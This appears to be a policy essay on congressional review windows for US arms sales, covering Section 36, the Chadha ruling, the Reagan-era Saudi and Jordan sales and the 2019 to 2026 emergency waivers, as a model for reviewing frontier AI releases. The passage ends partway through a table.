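# Legislative Review Windows as a Check on Frontier AI Releases

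## How a review window works and what the Supreme Court changed in 1983

A review window is a fixed period between the day the executive notifies the legislature of a decision and the day the decision may take effect. During that period legislators can study the decision, object to it and, if they have the votes, stop it. The United States has used such a window for its larger foreign arms sales since the 1970s. In 2026 the US government restricted the release of some advanced AI models, and members of Congress proposed a review window for exports of AI chips. Whether a comparable window for model releases would let Congress stop a release or only give it early notice depends heavily on procedure, and the record of arms sales shows how that procedure has worked in practice.

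How a legislature can object during a review window matters more than how many days the window lasts. The older American device is the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers, or a committee, cancel an executive act without the president's signature. When the law required both chambers to act, they used a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled the federal legislative veto unconstitutional. Arms sales law now relies on a joint resolution of disapproval, which follows the same path as a bill. It becomes law only if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

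Most measures in Congress die without a vote. A committee can fail to act on them, House leaders can decline to schedule a vote, and a Senate minority can filibuster, prolonging debate until the majority gives up or finds 60 votes to end it. A privileged resolution has a guaranteed fast procedure that avoids some or all of these obstacles. The procedure often includes discharge, a vote to take the measure away from a committee that has not acted on it.

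A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer may stage the release, giving the model first to selected users and later to the public, or may publish open weights, the model's trained parameters. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Arms exports have a milder form of the same problem. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) describes weapons as nearly impossible to track or take back once they have left American soil. The basic case for reviewing a release or export in advance is that it is hard or impossible to reverse.

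### Section 36, step by step

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act establishes the review window for arms sales. The full text is in the U.S. Code under *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*. The window covers two kinds of transaction. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to a foreign government, and Congress can block the letter of offer, the legal instrument for the deal. In a direct commercial sale, an American company is the seller, and Congress can block the company's export license. Only sales above a certain value go to Congress. The thresholds below come from the Congressional Research Service's guide to the process, *Arms Sales* (2026).

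| | Most buyers | NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the window | 30 calendar days | 15 calendar days |
| Major defense equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981 and has not changed them since, while prices have more than tripled. The review window therefore now covers sales that would have been too small to qualify in 1981. Military sales in fiscal year 2024 were also the highest in US history, according to Giroti.

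The formal process begins when the president sends a numbered certification to the Speaker of the House and to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. The committees have usually already had a confidential preview, under a practice known as tiered review. The certification lists the buyer, the price and the goods. For government sales, it must also state how sensitive the technology is and justify selling it despite that sensitivity. Either committee can then request information on sixteen further items listed in the U.S. Code, including whether the sale would contribute to an arms race or make a conflict more likely, how it would shift the region's military balance, and whether the buyer could get comparable arms elsewhere. The president must publish the unclassified text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

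This duty to inform is fairly demanding. Its weakness is that the executive writes all these assessments, and the president submits a sale only after deciding to go ahead with it. Section 36 doesn't require an outside opinion.

The clock counts calendar days, and a recess or adjournment does not stop it. If a notice arrives as members leave for August, most or all of its 30 days can pass before they return. The president can also waive the window by certifying that an emergency requires the sale at once.

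A senator who wants to stop a sale introduces a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the Foreign Relations Committee. If the committee doesn't report it within ten calendar days, any senator who favors the resolution can move to discharge the committee. For government sales to the close allies in the table, the wait is five days. The discharge motion is privileged, can't be amended, and can be debated for at most an hour. The motion to take up the resolution is also privileged. Debate on the resolution itself is limited to ten hours, so senators can't filibuster it, and they can't amend it either. A single senator can therefore make the whole Senate vote, at least on the discharge motion, even if the majority leader or the committee chair objects.

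The review window guarantees a vote only in the Senate. In the House, once the Foreign Affairs Committee reports a resolution, the motion to consider it is "highly privileged" and takes precedence over most other business. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act provides no way to discharge the committee, so the privilege doesn't apply at the stage where a resolution is most likely to fail. In current practice, even a reported resolution would probably come up under a special rule from the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control.

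The review window also leaves Congress little time. Suppose a senator introduces a resolution on day 1 against a government sale to an ordinary buyer. The committee can hold it until day 11. If the Senate then discharges and passes it within a day or two, and the House follows at once, it reaches the president around day 14. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return it, which takes it to about day 25, and any override needs two more votes. For a sale to a close ally, there isn't enough time if the committee is unwilling, because even with discharge on day 6 and passage by day 8, the president could hold the resolution past day 15. The Senate can shorten its own steps by unanimous consent, but a contested sale rarely has unanimous opposition. In 1986, Congress finished passing a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia on day 29, and the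 president vetoed it two weeks later.

If Congress misses the deadline, it can still block a sale by passing an ordinary law at any time until delivery. Acting early is better, though, because canceling after the foreign government has signed can damage relations with the buyer and leave the United States liable for breach of contract.

Section 36 also covers a product that changes after Congress reviews it. If the technology becomes more sensitive or more capable before delivery, the president must report and justify the upgrade at least 45 days before the goods go out. This duty lasts for ten years after the original certification. An upgrade that itself exceeds the dollar thresholds counts as a new sale and opens a new review window. If the chair and ranking member (the senior minority member) of either foreign affairs committee jointly ask, the president must also give 30 days' notice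 of the shipment.

### The window before 1983

In 1968 Congress delegated to the president the power to sell arms, but by the early 1970s many members were uneasy about the volume of sales. Congress responded with the Nelson-Bingham amendment of 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the amendment required the president to notify Congress of any offer worth $25 million or more. Congress then had 20 days to stop the sale by a concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber and which the president could not veto.

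In 1976 Congress lengthened the review period to 30 days, added a $7 million threshold for major defense equipment and required notice of commercial licenses. It extended the veto to those licenses in 1980 and created the 15-day window for allies in 1981.

Congress had made this kind of arrangement since 1932, when it let President Hoover reorganize the government subject to legislative review. The executive got a broad power, and Congress kept a check on its use. By 1975 there were 295 such provisions in 196 statutes, covering subjects such as federal pay, oil exports and the use of troops abroad. The Supreme Court ended them in 1983 in a case about a student visa.

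### *INS v. Chadha*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport. He came to the United States to study in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. Chadha conceded that he was deportable and asked for relief under a law that allowed the Attorney General to suspend deportation in cases of extreme hardship. An immigration judge granted the suspension in June 1974. The same law required a report to Congress and let either chamber, acting alone, cancel the suspension.

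Congress took no action for a year and a half. Then, on December 12, 1975, a week before the power lapsed, the chairman of a House subcommittee introduced a resolution against six of the 340 people whose cases his committee had reviewed, including Chadha. The House passed it four days later without debate, a recorded vote, or a printed copy for members to read. The resolution never went to the Senate or the president, yet it obliged the government to deport Chadha. He fought the order, and the immigration service took his side on the constitutional question.

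Seven of the nine justices ruled for Chadha. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six of them, began with the text of Article I of the Constitution. It gives legislative power to a Congress of two chambers and requires every bill to go to the president before it becomes law. A separate clause requires the same for every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs both chambers. The framers added that clause because James Madison worried that Congress might avoid the president's veto by calling a law something else.

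Burger judged whether the House had been legislating by what its resolution did. The resolution had the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislative branch, namely Chadha and the officials who now had to deport him. Without the veto provision, Congress could have produced that result only by passing a law, if at all. The Constitution expressly lists the few cases in which one chamber may act alone, such as impeachment and the Senate's approval of treaties. This veto was not among them, and its convenience did not make it constitutional. Congress had delegated the decision to the Attorney General and had to abide by that delegation until it changed the law.

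Justice Powell agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds. He thought the House had acted like a court by judging six named individuals without a hearing, and he would have decided the case on that basis alone. He noted that the majority's reasoning would apparently invalidate every legislative veto.

Justice White argued in dissent that modern government cannot run without delegating, and that the veto let Congress delegate without surrendering control. Without it, he said, Congress must either write impossibly detailed laws or leave policy to people nobody elected. Foreign arms sales were among his examples of disputes between the branches that the veto had resolved. He also argued that the executive's decision could be treated as a proposal for legislation, and the silence of both chambers as their consent. One chamber's objection would then only withhold an approval that the Constitution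 requires anyway. Burger replied that Congress cannot make law "by mere silence".

The arms veto required both chambers to agree, so its only defect under Burger's reading was that it bypassed the president. That was still clearly enough to invalidate it. White's theory did not easily support the veto either. If both chambers must object to block a sale, the sale can go ahead when only one has acquiesced, and White conceded that the two-chamber version "may present a different question".

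The U.S. Supreme Court left part of the deportation law's review process standing, which is just as important for any new window. In a footnote, Burger observed that without the veto the law still worked as a "report and wait" provision, a type the Court had approved in 1941. Under such a provision, the executive reports to Congress and then waits for a set period, during which Congress can pass a law. His example was the rules of federal courts, which could not take effect until Congress had had a chance to review them. In 1973 Congress used that opening to halt the proposed Rules of Evidence by statute, and it later revised them. So a review window without a legislative veto is lawful and can work, though this example doesn't show that Congress could as easily halt a president's own foreign policy.

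### The 1986 amendment and the arithmetic of a veto

The *Chadha* ruling did not concern arms sales, and for more than two years afterward the arms statute still provided for a concurrent resolution, which could no longer bind anyone. Congress fixed this on February 12, 1986 with Public Law 99-247, which Mortsolf, in *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue*, calls "unheralded, yet highly significant". The law changed only a few words of section 36, which had blocked a sale if Congress "adopts a concurrent resolution" objecting to it and now blocks one if Congress "enacts a joint resolution prohibiting" it. Congress kept the notices, the waiting period and the fast procedure in the Senate.

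The change greatly increased the number of votes Congress needs to block a sale. With every member voting, a concurrent resolution needed 51 senators and 218 representatives, so a president trying to save a sale had to hold 50 senators or 218 representatives. Under the present rule, the president can veto a resolution that passes both chambers, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives are therefore enough to save the sale. Absences lower these numbers because an override needs two-thirds of those voting. If ten senators are absent, 31 are enough. The Saudi missile sale of 1986 survived with exactly 34 Senate votes.

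A veto is nearly automatic here, unlike for most legislation, because the resolution always targets something the president has just decided to do. The president's own party normally holds well over a third of each chamber, so to override the veto, Congress now has to persuade a large part of that party to publicly reverse the president on a matter of foreign policy.

It also means that a joint resolution of disapproval has no more legal effect than an ordinary statute. Congress could forbid any given sale by law even without section 36. The section usefully adds information, a delay, and a vote that Senate leaders cannot prevent, but it does not give Congress a veto.

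*Chadha* left Congress a stronger option, which was to require an enacted law approving each sale, so that a sale would be blocked if Congress did nothing. The 1974 budget law already required such approval when a president wanted to cancel spending permanently. The history of the deportation law suggests why Congress might hesitate. In 1948 Congress made every suspension of deportation depend on an affirmative vote of both chambers. Within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that the rule was unworkable, with thousands of cases arriving annually. That objection is weaker for major arms sales, which are fewer, and weaker still for frontier model releases, which are the fewest of the three. In 1986 Congress kept the delegation and accepted the weaker check.

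### 274 resolutions and no blocked sale

By May 2022, members of Congress had introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales under these provisions (172 concurrent and 102 joint), according to the Congressional Research Service. No resolution had blocked a sale as of March 2026, when the service updated its guide. One joint resolution did become law, in 1985, and led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

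The total overstates how contested the sales were. On September 7, 1976, senators introduced 61 concurrent resolutions against sales to countries including Iran, Pakistan, Norway and Australia. That is more than a third of all the concurrent resolutions on the list, and neither chamber passed any of them. Of the 172, only three got out of committee, and only one came to a floor vote in both chambers. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate let the sale through by 52 to 48.

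From the end of 1974 to June 1983, simple majorities in both chambers could have stopped any notified arms sale, but they never did. *Chadha* raised the number of votes needed, which certainly explains a good part of the empty record after 1983, but not the record before it. Congress did use legislative vetoes in other areas in the decades before the ruling. It rejected 23 of the 115 reorganization plans that presidents submitted, and one chamber or the other rejected 65 of the hundreds of spending delays they proposed. Part of the difference may be procedural, since one chamber could reject a spending delay but blocking an arms sale took both. Another part is probably that a foreign government already expects delivery when Congress is notified of an arms sale, which makes the sale harder to refuse than a reorganization plan.

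A count of blocked sales would also miss any that a president never proposed for fear that Congress would block them. The Congressional Research Service thinks there may have been some, and finds that strong opposition in Congress has changed the timing and contents of other sales.

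## Arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Jordan, 1981 to 1986

President Ronald Reagan came close to losing three arms sales to Arab governments, and all three changed under pressure from Congress. In 1981 Saudi Arabia got its radar aircraft, with written conditions. In 1985 Congress postponed a package of fighters and missiles for Jordan, and Reagan later withdrew it. In 1986 Saudi Arabia got most of the missiles it had asked for, but none of the shoulder-fired ones. How much credit the review window deserves depends on when each change came and how easily a president could undo it.

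### Radar aircraft for Saudi Arabia, 1981

The AWACS (airborne warning and control system) is a Boeing 707 with a radar that can detect a high-flying bomber 360 nautical miles away. Its crew can direct fighters toward the target. In 1981 Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia five of these aircraft, along with 1,177 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, six tanker aircraft, 22 ground radars, and extra fuel tanks for F-15 fighters the Saudis had already bought. The package cost $8.5 billion. A Heritage Foundation paper, *The AWACS Sale* (1981), called it the largest arms deal in history.

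The fuel tanks were politically awkward because they went against an earlier presidential assurance. President Carter had got the F-15s through the Senate in 1978, by 54 votes to 44, partly by assuring senators that the United States would not supply equipment to extend their range. The new tanks would increase the planes' combat radius by 70 to 80 percent. Carter decided in principle to abandon his assurance after he lost the 1980 election, and Reagan carried out the decision, which gave senators in 1981 a recent reason to doubt presidential promises about arms sales.

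Opposition formed months before the review window opened. Fifty-four senators urged Reagan on June 24 not to send the proposal, and that same day two representatives introduced a resolution against it with 224 co-sponsors. Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, had already persuaded the administration to delay the package so that officials could consult members.

Congress received formal notice of the AWACS sale to Saudi Arabia on October 1, the morning of Reagan's *Press Conference on Reasoning Behind AWACS Sales to Saudi Arabia* (1981). The House disapproved the sale on October 14 by 301 to 111. The next day Senator Claiborne Pell suggested that the administration take the package back and restudy it. James Buckley, the under secretary of state in charge of arms sales, refused, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan Administration in Last Ditch Effort to Save AWACS Deal*.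 The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then voted against the sale by 9 to 8.

This was a concurrent resolution, so Reagan could not veto it and had to stop it in the Senate. On October 28, day 27 of the window, he sent Baker a letter of commitments, and the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48. Three more votes for the resolution would have blocked the sale.

Reagan's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1986) sets out what he had promised. He would not transfer the aircraft until he had certified to Congress that:

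- the two governments had a security plan in place, at least as strict as the one for American AWACS abroad, with continual on-site inspection by Americans for the life of the aircraft;
- Saudi Arabia would share everything it learned from the aircraft with the United States, continuously and completely;
- no other country would get access to the equipment or the data unless both governments agreed, and only screened Saudis and Americans would handle either;
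- the aircraft would fly only inside Saudi Arabia, unless both governments agreed otherwise, and only for defensive purposes as the United States defined them;
- the command arrangements guaranteed all of this;
- the sale contributed directly to regional stability, and Saudi Arabia had substantially helped to bring about significant progress toward settling the region's disputes peacefully.

Most of these terms predated the letter. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had told the Foreign Relations Committee on October 5 that the Saudis accepted a ban on flights beyond their borders without American consent, a ban on maintenance by third countries, constant data sharing, American ownership of the software and an American-approved security plan. *The AWACS Sale* listed all of these terms 12 days before the Senate vote. The letter turned periodic inspections into continual ones and added the standard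 for security, the command arrangements and the condition about peace. It also required a certification before delivery, but it did not reduce the number of aircraft. The Saudis may have accepted Haig's list because of the opposition that had been building since the spring, but in that case the pressure had most of its effect before the review window opened.

The letter was only a promise, like Carter's. In August 1985 the U.S. Congress wrote the letter's text into law as section 131 of the *International Security and Development Cooperation Act of 1985*, which required the president to certify the six conditions before delivering the aircraft. Congress had time to do this because the first delivery was almost four years away when the Senate voted on the sale.

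Reagan certified the conditions on June 18, 1986. Most of his covering letter dealt with the last one, progress toward peace, and cited Saudi mediation in Lebanon, money for Jordan and a 1982 Arab peace plan. Many members of Congress would have disagreed. Six weeks earlier both chambers had voted by large margins against selling the Saudis missiles, and opponents of the sale complained that the Saudis had not helped the peace process. But section 131 left the judgment to the president, so the peace condition depended on what Reagan was willing to call progress. That made it harder to check than the conditions on security and data, which were specific enough to inspect.

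### Fighters and missiles for Jordan, 1985

On October 21, 1985, Reagan notified Congress of a $1.9 billion sale to Jordan that included 40 fighters and mobile Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. He saw it as an inducement for King Hussein to negotiate directly with Israel, while opponents wanted the negotiations to come first. The Los Angeles Times' *73 Senators Ask Hedge on Jordan Arms* quoted the House Republican leader, Robert Michel, who saw "no possibility whatsoever" of House approval. Bob Dole, Baker's Republican successor as Senate majority leader, did not know whether he could vote for it.

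On October 24 the Senate voted 97 to 1 for a compromise, S.J.Res. 228, which Richard Lugar, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had proposed. It made any letter of offer for the advanced weapons invalid before March 1, 1986, unless "direct and meaningful" peace negotiations were under way. The House gave final approval on November 12, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Jordan Arms Sale OKd* (1985) reported, and Reagan signed the resolution on November 25.

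S.J.Res. 228 became law, but it delayed the sale rather than prohibiting it. The sale could go ahead after a set date, or earlier if talks began. The resolution was ordinary legislation, and it took effect because the president chose to sign it. It did not use the Act's procedure for blocking a sale, which in 1985 still called for a concurrent resolution.

Reagan signed the resolution delaying the Jordan sale because he otherwise risked an outright rejection. On the day of the Senate vote, House leaders of both parties introduced a resolution to reject the sale, with about 275 signatures, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Passes Resolution by 97-1 Vote to Delay Arms Sale to Jordan*. That was a majority of the House and about 15 short of two-thirds. Senate Republican leaders had drafted the compromise to spare the administration a humiliating defeat, the Jewish Telegraphic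 Agency's *House Unit Acts on Arms to Jordan* reported. Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1985) said that he had "neither sought nor encouraged" the resolution, but that the administration would not object to it.

Christopher Dodd cast the only Senate vote against the measure because it lacked the guaranteed right he had requested to reject the sale after March 1 if talks had not begun. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered adding this right but approved the Senate's text unchanged.

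Congress did not need the guarantee, because Reagan withdrew the proposal early in 1986 when he still could not find the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Strives to Retain Votes on Sale to Saudis* (1986). It was the only one of the three sales that Congress stopped, but it is not recorded as a blocked sale. The delay also did diplomatic damage. King Hussein accused the United States of reneging and warned that relations would suffer, the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Assails Delay on Arms* reported.

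### Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986

The next proposal for Saudi Arabia was much smaller than the AWACS package. Time's *Stinging Rebuff for the Saudis* reports that in the fall of 1985 the administration cut twelve Black Hawk helicopters, about a dozen new F-15s and kits to upgrade 60 older F-15s from a list that the Saudis and the Pentagon had drawn up. That left $354 million of missiles: 1,666 Sidewinders, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles and 800 Stingers with 200 launchers.

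Members of both chambers feared that terrorists would get hold of the Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile that one person can carry and fire from the shoulder. *A Yellow Light for U.S. Arms Sales to the Saudis* (Phillips, 1986) accepted the case for more Sidewinders but urged the administration to drop the Stingers or postpone the whole sale. The package lost heavily in both chambers, even though Israel and its main lobby in Washington had decided not to fight it.

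| Day | Date in 1986 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | April 8 | Reagan notifies Congress |
| 28 | May 6 | The Senate disapproves the sale, 73 to 22 |
| 29 | May 7 | The House disapproves it, 356 to 62 |
| 30 | May 8 | The review window ends |
| 42 | May 20 | Saudi Arabia withdraws its request for Stingers |
| 43 | May 21 | Reagan vetoes the resolution and tells Dole that he will leave the Stingers out |
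| 58 | June 5 | The Senate votes 66 to 34 to override, one vote short |

In his *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Bill* (1986), Reagan argued that refusing the missiles would damage America's reputation as a dependable ally while Iran threatened the Persian Gulf. He needed 34 senators to sustain the veto and had 22 from the May vote. He gained the other 12 when eight senators switched sides and four who had been absent in May voted with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arms OKd by 1 Vote in Senate* (1986).

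Reagan lobbied hard for the sale, and so did former President Carter. On the morning of the vote, 75 senators came to breakfast at the White House. Even so, only four of the 18 Republican senators seeking reelection that year voted with the president.

### Why Reagan waited after day 30

The House voted a day before the window ended, so the resolution could not become law in time unless Reagan signed it at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that, without an enacted prohibition, the government can sign the contract at any time after the 30 days end. So from May 9, nothing in the Act appears to have stopped Reagan from going ahead with the sale before he decided on the resolution, but he waited another four weeks.

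His reasons seem to have been practical. In his May 21 letter to Dole, Reagan (1986) made the sale depend on the outcome in the Senate: "If my veto is sustained, I will proceed". An override would have turned the resolution into an ordinary law, which can stop a sale at any time before delivery. Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986) on the resolution put delivery of the missiles between 1989 and 1991. If he had signed a contract in May and lost the override vote in June, he would have had to break an agreement with the Saudi government, whereas waiting delayed him by about a month.

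Reagan also had a recent reminder that Congress could act after a review had ended. Mortsolf recounts that in December 1983 Congress banned a sale of naval sonar to Spain after the review was over and production had begun, though it repealed the ban ten months later. Reagan also could not risk annoying anyone. Two days before the override vote, White House officials counted exactly 34 commitments, and they could easily have lost one if he had signed the deal early.

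The long wait for delivery therefore did more than the 30-day limit to keep the Senate's vote meaningful. If a product is ready for release the day the review window closes, as a finished AI model may be, Congress has no later chance to stop it.

### What the near-defeats won

Judged by whether the sales went through, the review window failed most clearly on the AWACS sale, since Reagan proposed five aircraft and certified five for transfer. It failed only in part on the missiles, because the final deal was worth $265 million, about three-quarters of the original $354 million. It did not fail on Jordan, where the sale did not go through.

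The window can also be read as having worked, because the president had to accept a smaller or more restricted sale. Alan Cranston, who led the opposition in the Senate, estimated that Reagan had cut the missile package by about 90 percent to get it through. But his starting point was the multibillion-dollar sale that officials first considered. Most of the reduction came before Congress received any notice, and the Stingers accounted for only $89 million of it. The *Los Angeles Times* and *Time* both attribute the earlier cuts to fear of Congress, which would make them the window's largest effect. How much of the first list the administration would have approved without the window is hard to know. A buyer can ask for more than it expects to get, so 90 percent is best treated as an upper limit on the window's effect.

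There is better evidence that removing the Stingers decided the final vote. William Armstrong of Colorado held out until the last minute before casting the deciding vote for Reagan, and he explained afterward that he had switched because the Stingers had been dropped from the sale. If he had voted the other way, the Senate would have overridden the veto, and the House had already opposed the sale by far more than two-thirds. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) for May 20 records that he passed on the news about the Stingers and thought it had "picked up some votes".

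Other senators gave different reasons. Hecht (1986), a Nevada Republican, told the Senate that his view of the sale had not changed. He said removing the Stingers made it "more palatable", but his main concern was the prestige of the presidency. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, thought the earlier votes had already sent the Saudis a signal and now wanted to support the president's right to conduct foreign policy. Removing the Stingers was probably necessary to save the sale, but it would not have been enough without the senators who were reluctant to defeat a president in public.

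Those explanations make it harder to judge what would have happened in May under the old law. The votes as cast would have killed the missile sale on day 29 by concurrent resolution, a power Congress had formally given up only three months earlier. But a senator who expects a veto can vote against a sale at little risk of stopping it. Eight of the 73 changed their minds once their votes could decide the outcome, and some might have supported Reagan in May if that vote had been final. With a margin of 51 votes, the resolution would probably still have passed.

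Reagan told Dole that he would have to send Congress a new notice if the Saudis asked for Stingers again, so the administration could not quietly restore the missiles through the same sale. The victory was still limited. The administration pointed out in its policy statement that the Saudis already had the types of missile in the sale, so Congress had only prevented an increase in their stock of Stingers.

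Promises about how the weapons would be used were weaker. Carter's assurance about the F-15s lasted less than three years. In the mid-1970s the executive branch had calmed opposition to a sale of Hawk missiles to Jordan by agreeing to install them at fixed sites, where they threatened Israel less, but the 1985 package offered Jordan mobile Hawks. The AWACS commitments held up better because Congress had made them law before the aircraft were due.

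The participants disagreed about who had won in 1986. Reagan called the vote "a big win" in his *Diary Entry* (1986) for June 5, and Lugar thought the president had again shown that he could prevail on close foreign policy questions. Cranston thought Congress had discredited the policy behind the sale. Mel Levine, who had led the opposition in the House, said he was drafting a bill to make it easier for a majority to block an arms sale.

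## Arms sales to the Gulf states and Israel, 2019 to 2026

On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified Congress of 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. He declared that an emergency required them immediately, which removed the review window. Members of Congress had informally held up 15 of the transfers, six of them for more than a year, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State’s Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). Many members did not want to supply more bombs for the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE were fighting the Houthis, a rebel movement supported by Iran. The United Nations attributed 10,852 civilian casualties between March 2015 and November 2018 to their coalition's airstrikes.

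Presidents had rarely used the emergency waiver before then, but secretaries of state have since used it on at least nine dates, for far larger sums.

### The waiver clause

Section 36 lets the president go ahead with a sale immediately if the formal notice states that an emergency requires it "in the national security interests of the United States". According to the Congressional Research Service, the notice must come with a detailed justification that describes the emergency and the interests at stake. An executive order delegates this power to the secretary of state.

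The clause waives only the waiting period. Congress still receives notice, and senators can still force a vote on a resolution of disapproval. But the government can offer the contract or license the export on the day it gives notice, so any vote comes afterward.

The Act does not define an emergency, cap the value of the sales or require anyone outside the executive to agree. Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act contains a stricter waiver. It lets the president set aside the arms export rules for sales vital to US security, but only for $750 million in cash sales a year and $500 million for any one country, and only after consulting four congressional committees. Pompeo's package was more than ten times the $750 million yearly limit.

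The Inspector General listed three earlier uses of the section 36 waiver. President Carter used it for North Yemen in 1979, when its conflict with South Yemen escalated. President Reagan used it for Saudi Arabia in 1984, during the Iran-Iraq war, and President George H. W. Bush did so again in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The list may be incomplete, because the Congressional Research Service also counts Israel and Kuwait among the buyers under the waiver before 2019. In all three listed cases, there was a war on or near the buyer's border. Pompeo justified the 2019 waiver by saying that Iran had directed repeated drone and missile attacks on Saudi Arabia and the UAE through the Houthis.

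### Fifty days of preparation

Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the Inspector General to investigate in June 2019. The report did not come out until August 2020, after President Trump had removed the Inspector General, Steve Linick. Pompeo sent a written statement instead of giving an interview. The State Department redacted the public version, but the committee's chairman, Engel (2020), sent members the full unclassified text.

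According to that text, informal holds were blocking 16 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in late March 2019. Pompeo asked for ways to proceed, and on April 3 his staff first proposed declaring an emergency. On May 4, after reading drafts of the declaration and its justification, he told his staff to finish the process by May 24. He made the formal decision on the evening of May 23.

The State Department spent 50 days preparing the emergency declaration. If it had formally notified Congress on April 3, the ordinary 30-day window would have ended on May 3, the day before Pompeo set his deadline. The Act allowed this, because informal holds have no legal force. A need for speed therefore can't fully explain the choice to declare an emergency. Department officials told the investigators they thought congressional review was hindering arms exports.

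Pompeo's position has some merit. His staff cited the Iranian threat from the start, officials said his final decision coincided with increased threat activity related to Iran, and a threat that builds for weeks can still be real. But the department had plenty of time to begin a normal review while it watched the threat develop.

### How soon the weapons arrived

The investigators worked between October and December 2019, five to seven months after the declaration. By then the buyers had taken full delivery of four of the 22 transfers. The State Department expected deliveries of five others to start in 2020 or later.

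The commercial sales moved faster than the government sales. By June 2019 the State Department had issued all 13 export licenses and approved the UAE's transfer of some guided bombs to Jordan. The eight government sales were worth $3.9 billion, but by November the buyers had accepted and funded only $20 million of that. The Defense Department had issued six letters of offer, of which the buyers had signed three and rejected one. Some items were also unlikely emergency needs, such as training for the UAE's presidential guard and a "transformation project" at the Saudi defense ministry.

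However, the waiver probably sped up delivery of the precision-guided bombs, which were among the first items to arrive and were the weapons members had most wanted to stop. A 30-day wait would have made little difference to when much of the rest arrived.

The Inspector General concluded that Pompeo had followed the Act. The office did not judge whether there had been an emergency, because the Act leaves the term undefined and gives the executive wide discretion. Pompeo claimed "full" vindication (Finnegan, *Pompeo says 'full' vindication, but watchdog report finds fault*, 2020). Engel replied that "the emergency was a sham" (Democracy Now!, *State Department IG, Third of the Year, Clears Secretary Pompeo*, 2020). The finding that Pompeo complied was accurate, but it meant only that he had sent Congress the right documents. The Inspector General also found that the department had not fully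 assessed the risk to civilians from the guided bombs.

The text that Engel circulated also reports that, between January 2017 and the review, the State Department approved 4,221 transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE that were too small to require notice to Congress. These transfers included components of precision-guided bombs and were worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, more than the whole emergency package. In 2018 and 2019, a senior official told Pompeo that the department would approve more of these small transfers even though Congress was holding larger ones of similar items. All of this was lawful. A review window with a value threshold doesn't cover a large flow of goods if each transaction is small.

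### Three resolutions and three vetoes

Senators responded to the declaration by introducing 22 joint resolutions of disapproval, one for each transfer. On June 20, 2019, the Senate passed two separately and the other 20 together. The House took up only three, which covered sales of guided bombs, missiles or their parts worth about $2.5 billion in total. On July 17 the House passed two of the resolutions by 238 to 190 and the third by 237 to 190. Trump vetoed all three on July 24, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes on July 29.

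| Resolution | What it would have stopped | Senate, June 20 | Override vote, July 29 | Votes needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.J.Res. 36 | Paveway guided bombs for Saudi Arabia, and production of their parts there | 53 to 45 | 45 to 40 | 57 | 12 |
| S.J.Res. 37 | Maverick missiles and Paveway bombs for the UAE | 51 to 45 | 45 to 39 | 56 | 11 |
| S.J.Res. 38 | Fuzes for Saudi Paveway bombs | 53 to 45 | 46 to 41 | 58 | 12 |

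Between 13 and 16 senators missed each override vote, but the overrides would have failed even with full attendance. In June, with 98 senators voting, supporters of the first resolution were 13 votes short of two-thirds. Seven Republican senators voted for S.J.Res. 36 that month, but an override would have needed 20 if every senator voted and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus were in favor. The House never got to vote on an override, which would have needed 286 votes there, 48 more than supporters had in July.

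In 1986 Reagan dropped the Stinger missiles from the sale to save his veto, which survived by one vote. Trump had about a dozen votes to spare, so he did not need to bargain.

The Senate passed its resolutions 27 days after the notice, and the House followed on day 54. An ordinary 30-day window would have closed in between, so Congress might have failed to block the sales even without the waiver. But the waiver took away its chance to vote before the deals went ahead. Reagan had held back his missile sale until the override vote, whereas in 2019 the State Department issued every export license before the House voted.

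### Waivers from 2022 to 2026

President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, used the waiver on five dates, for Ukraine and Israel. His successor, Marco Rubio, had used it on four dates by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists the waivers up to March 2026, and the political news service Legis1 summarizes an update that added the May waivers.

The public notices contain little information about the reasons for the emergency declarations. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) quotes the statement, used in all the May announcements, that the secretary has determined that an emergency exists and has provided a detailed justification. Because that justification goes to Congress rather than into the notices, the last column of the table gives the background conflict for each sale.

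| Notice | Buyer | Main items | Value | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2022 | Ukraine | Non-standard ammunition | $165 million | Russian invasion |
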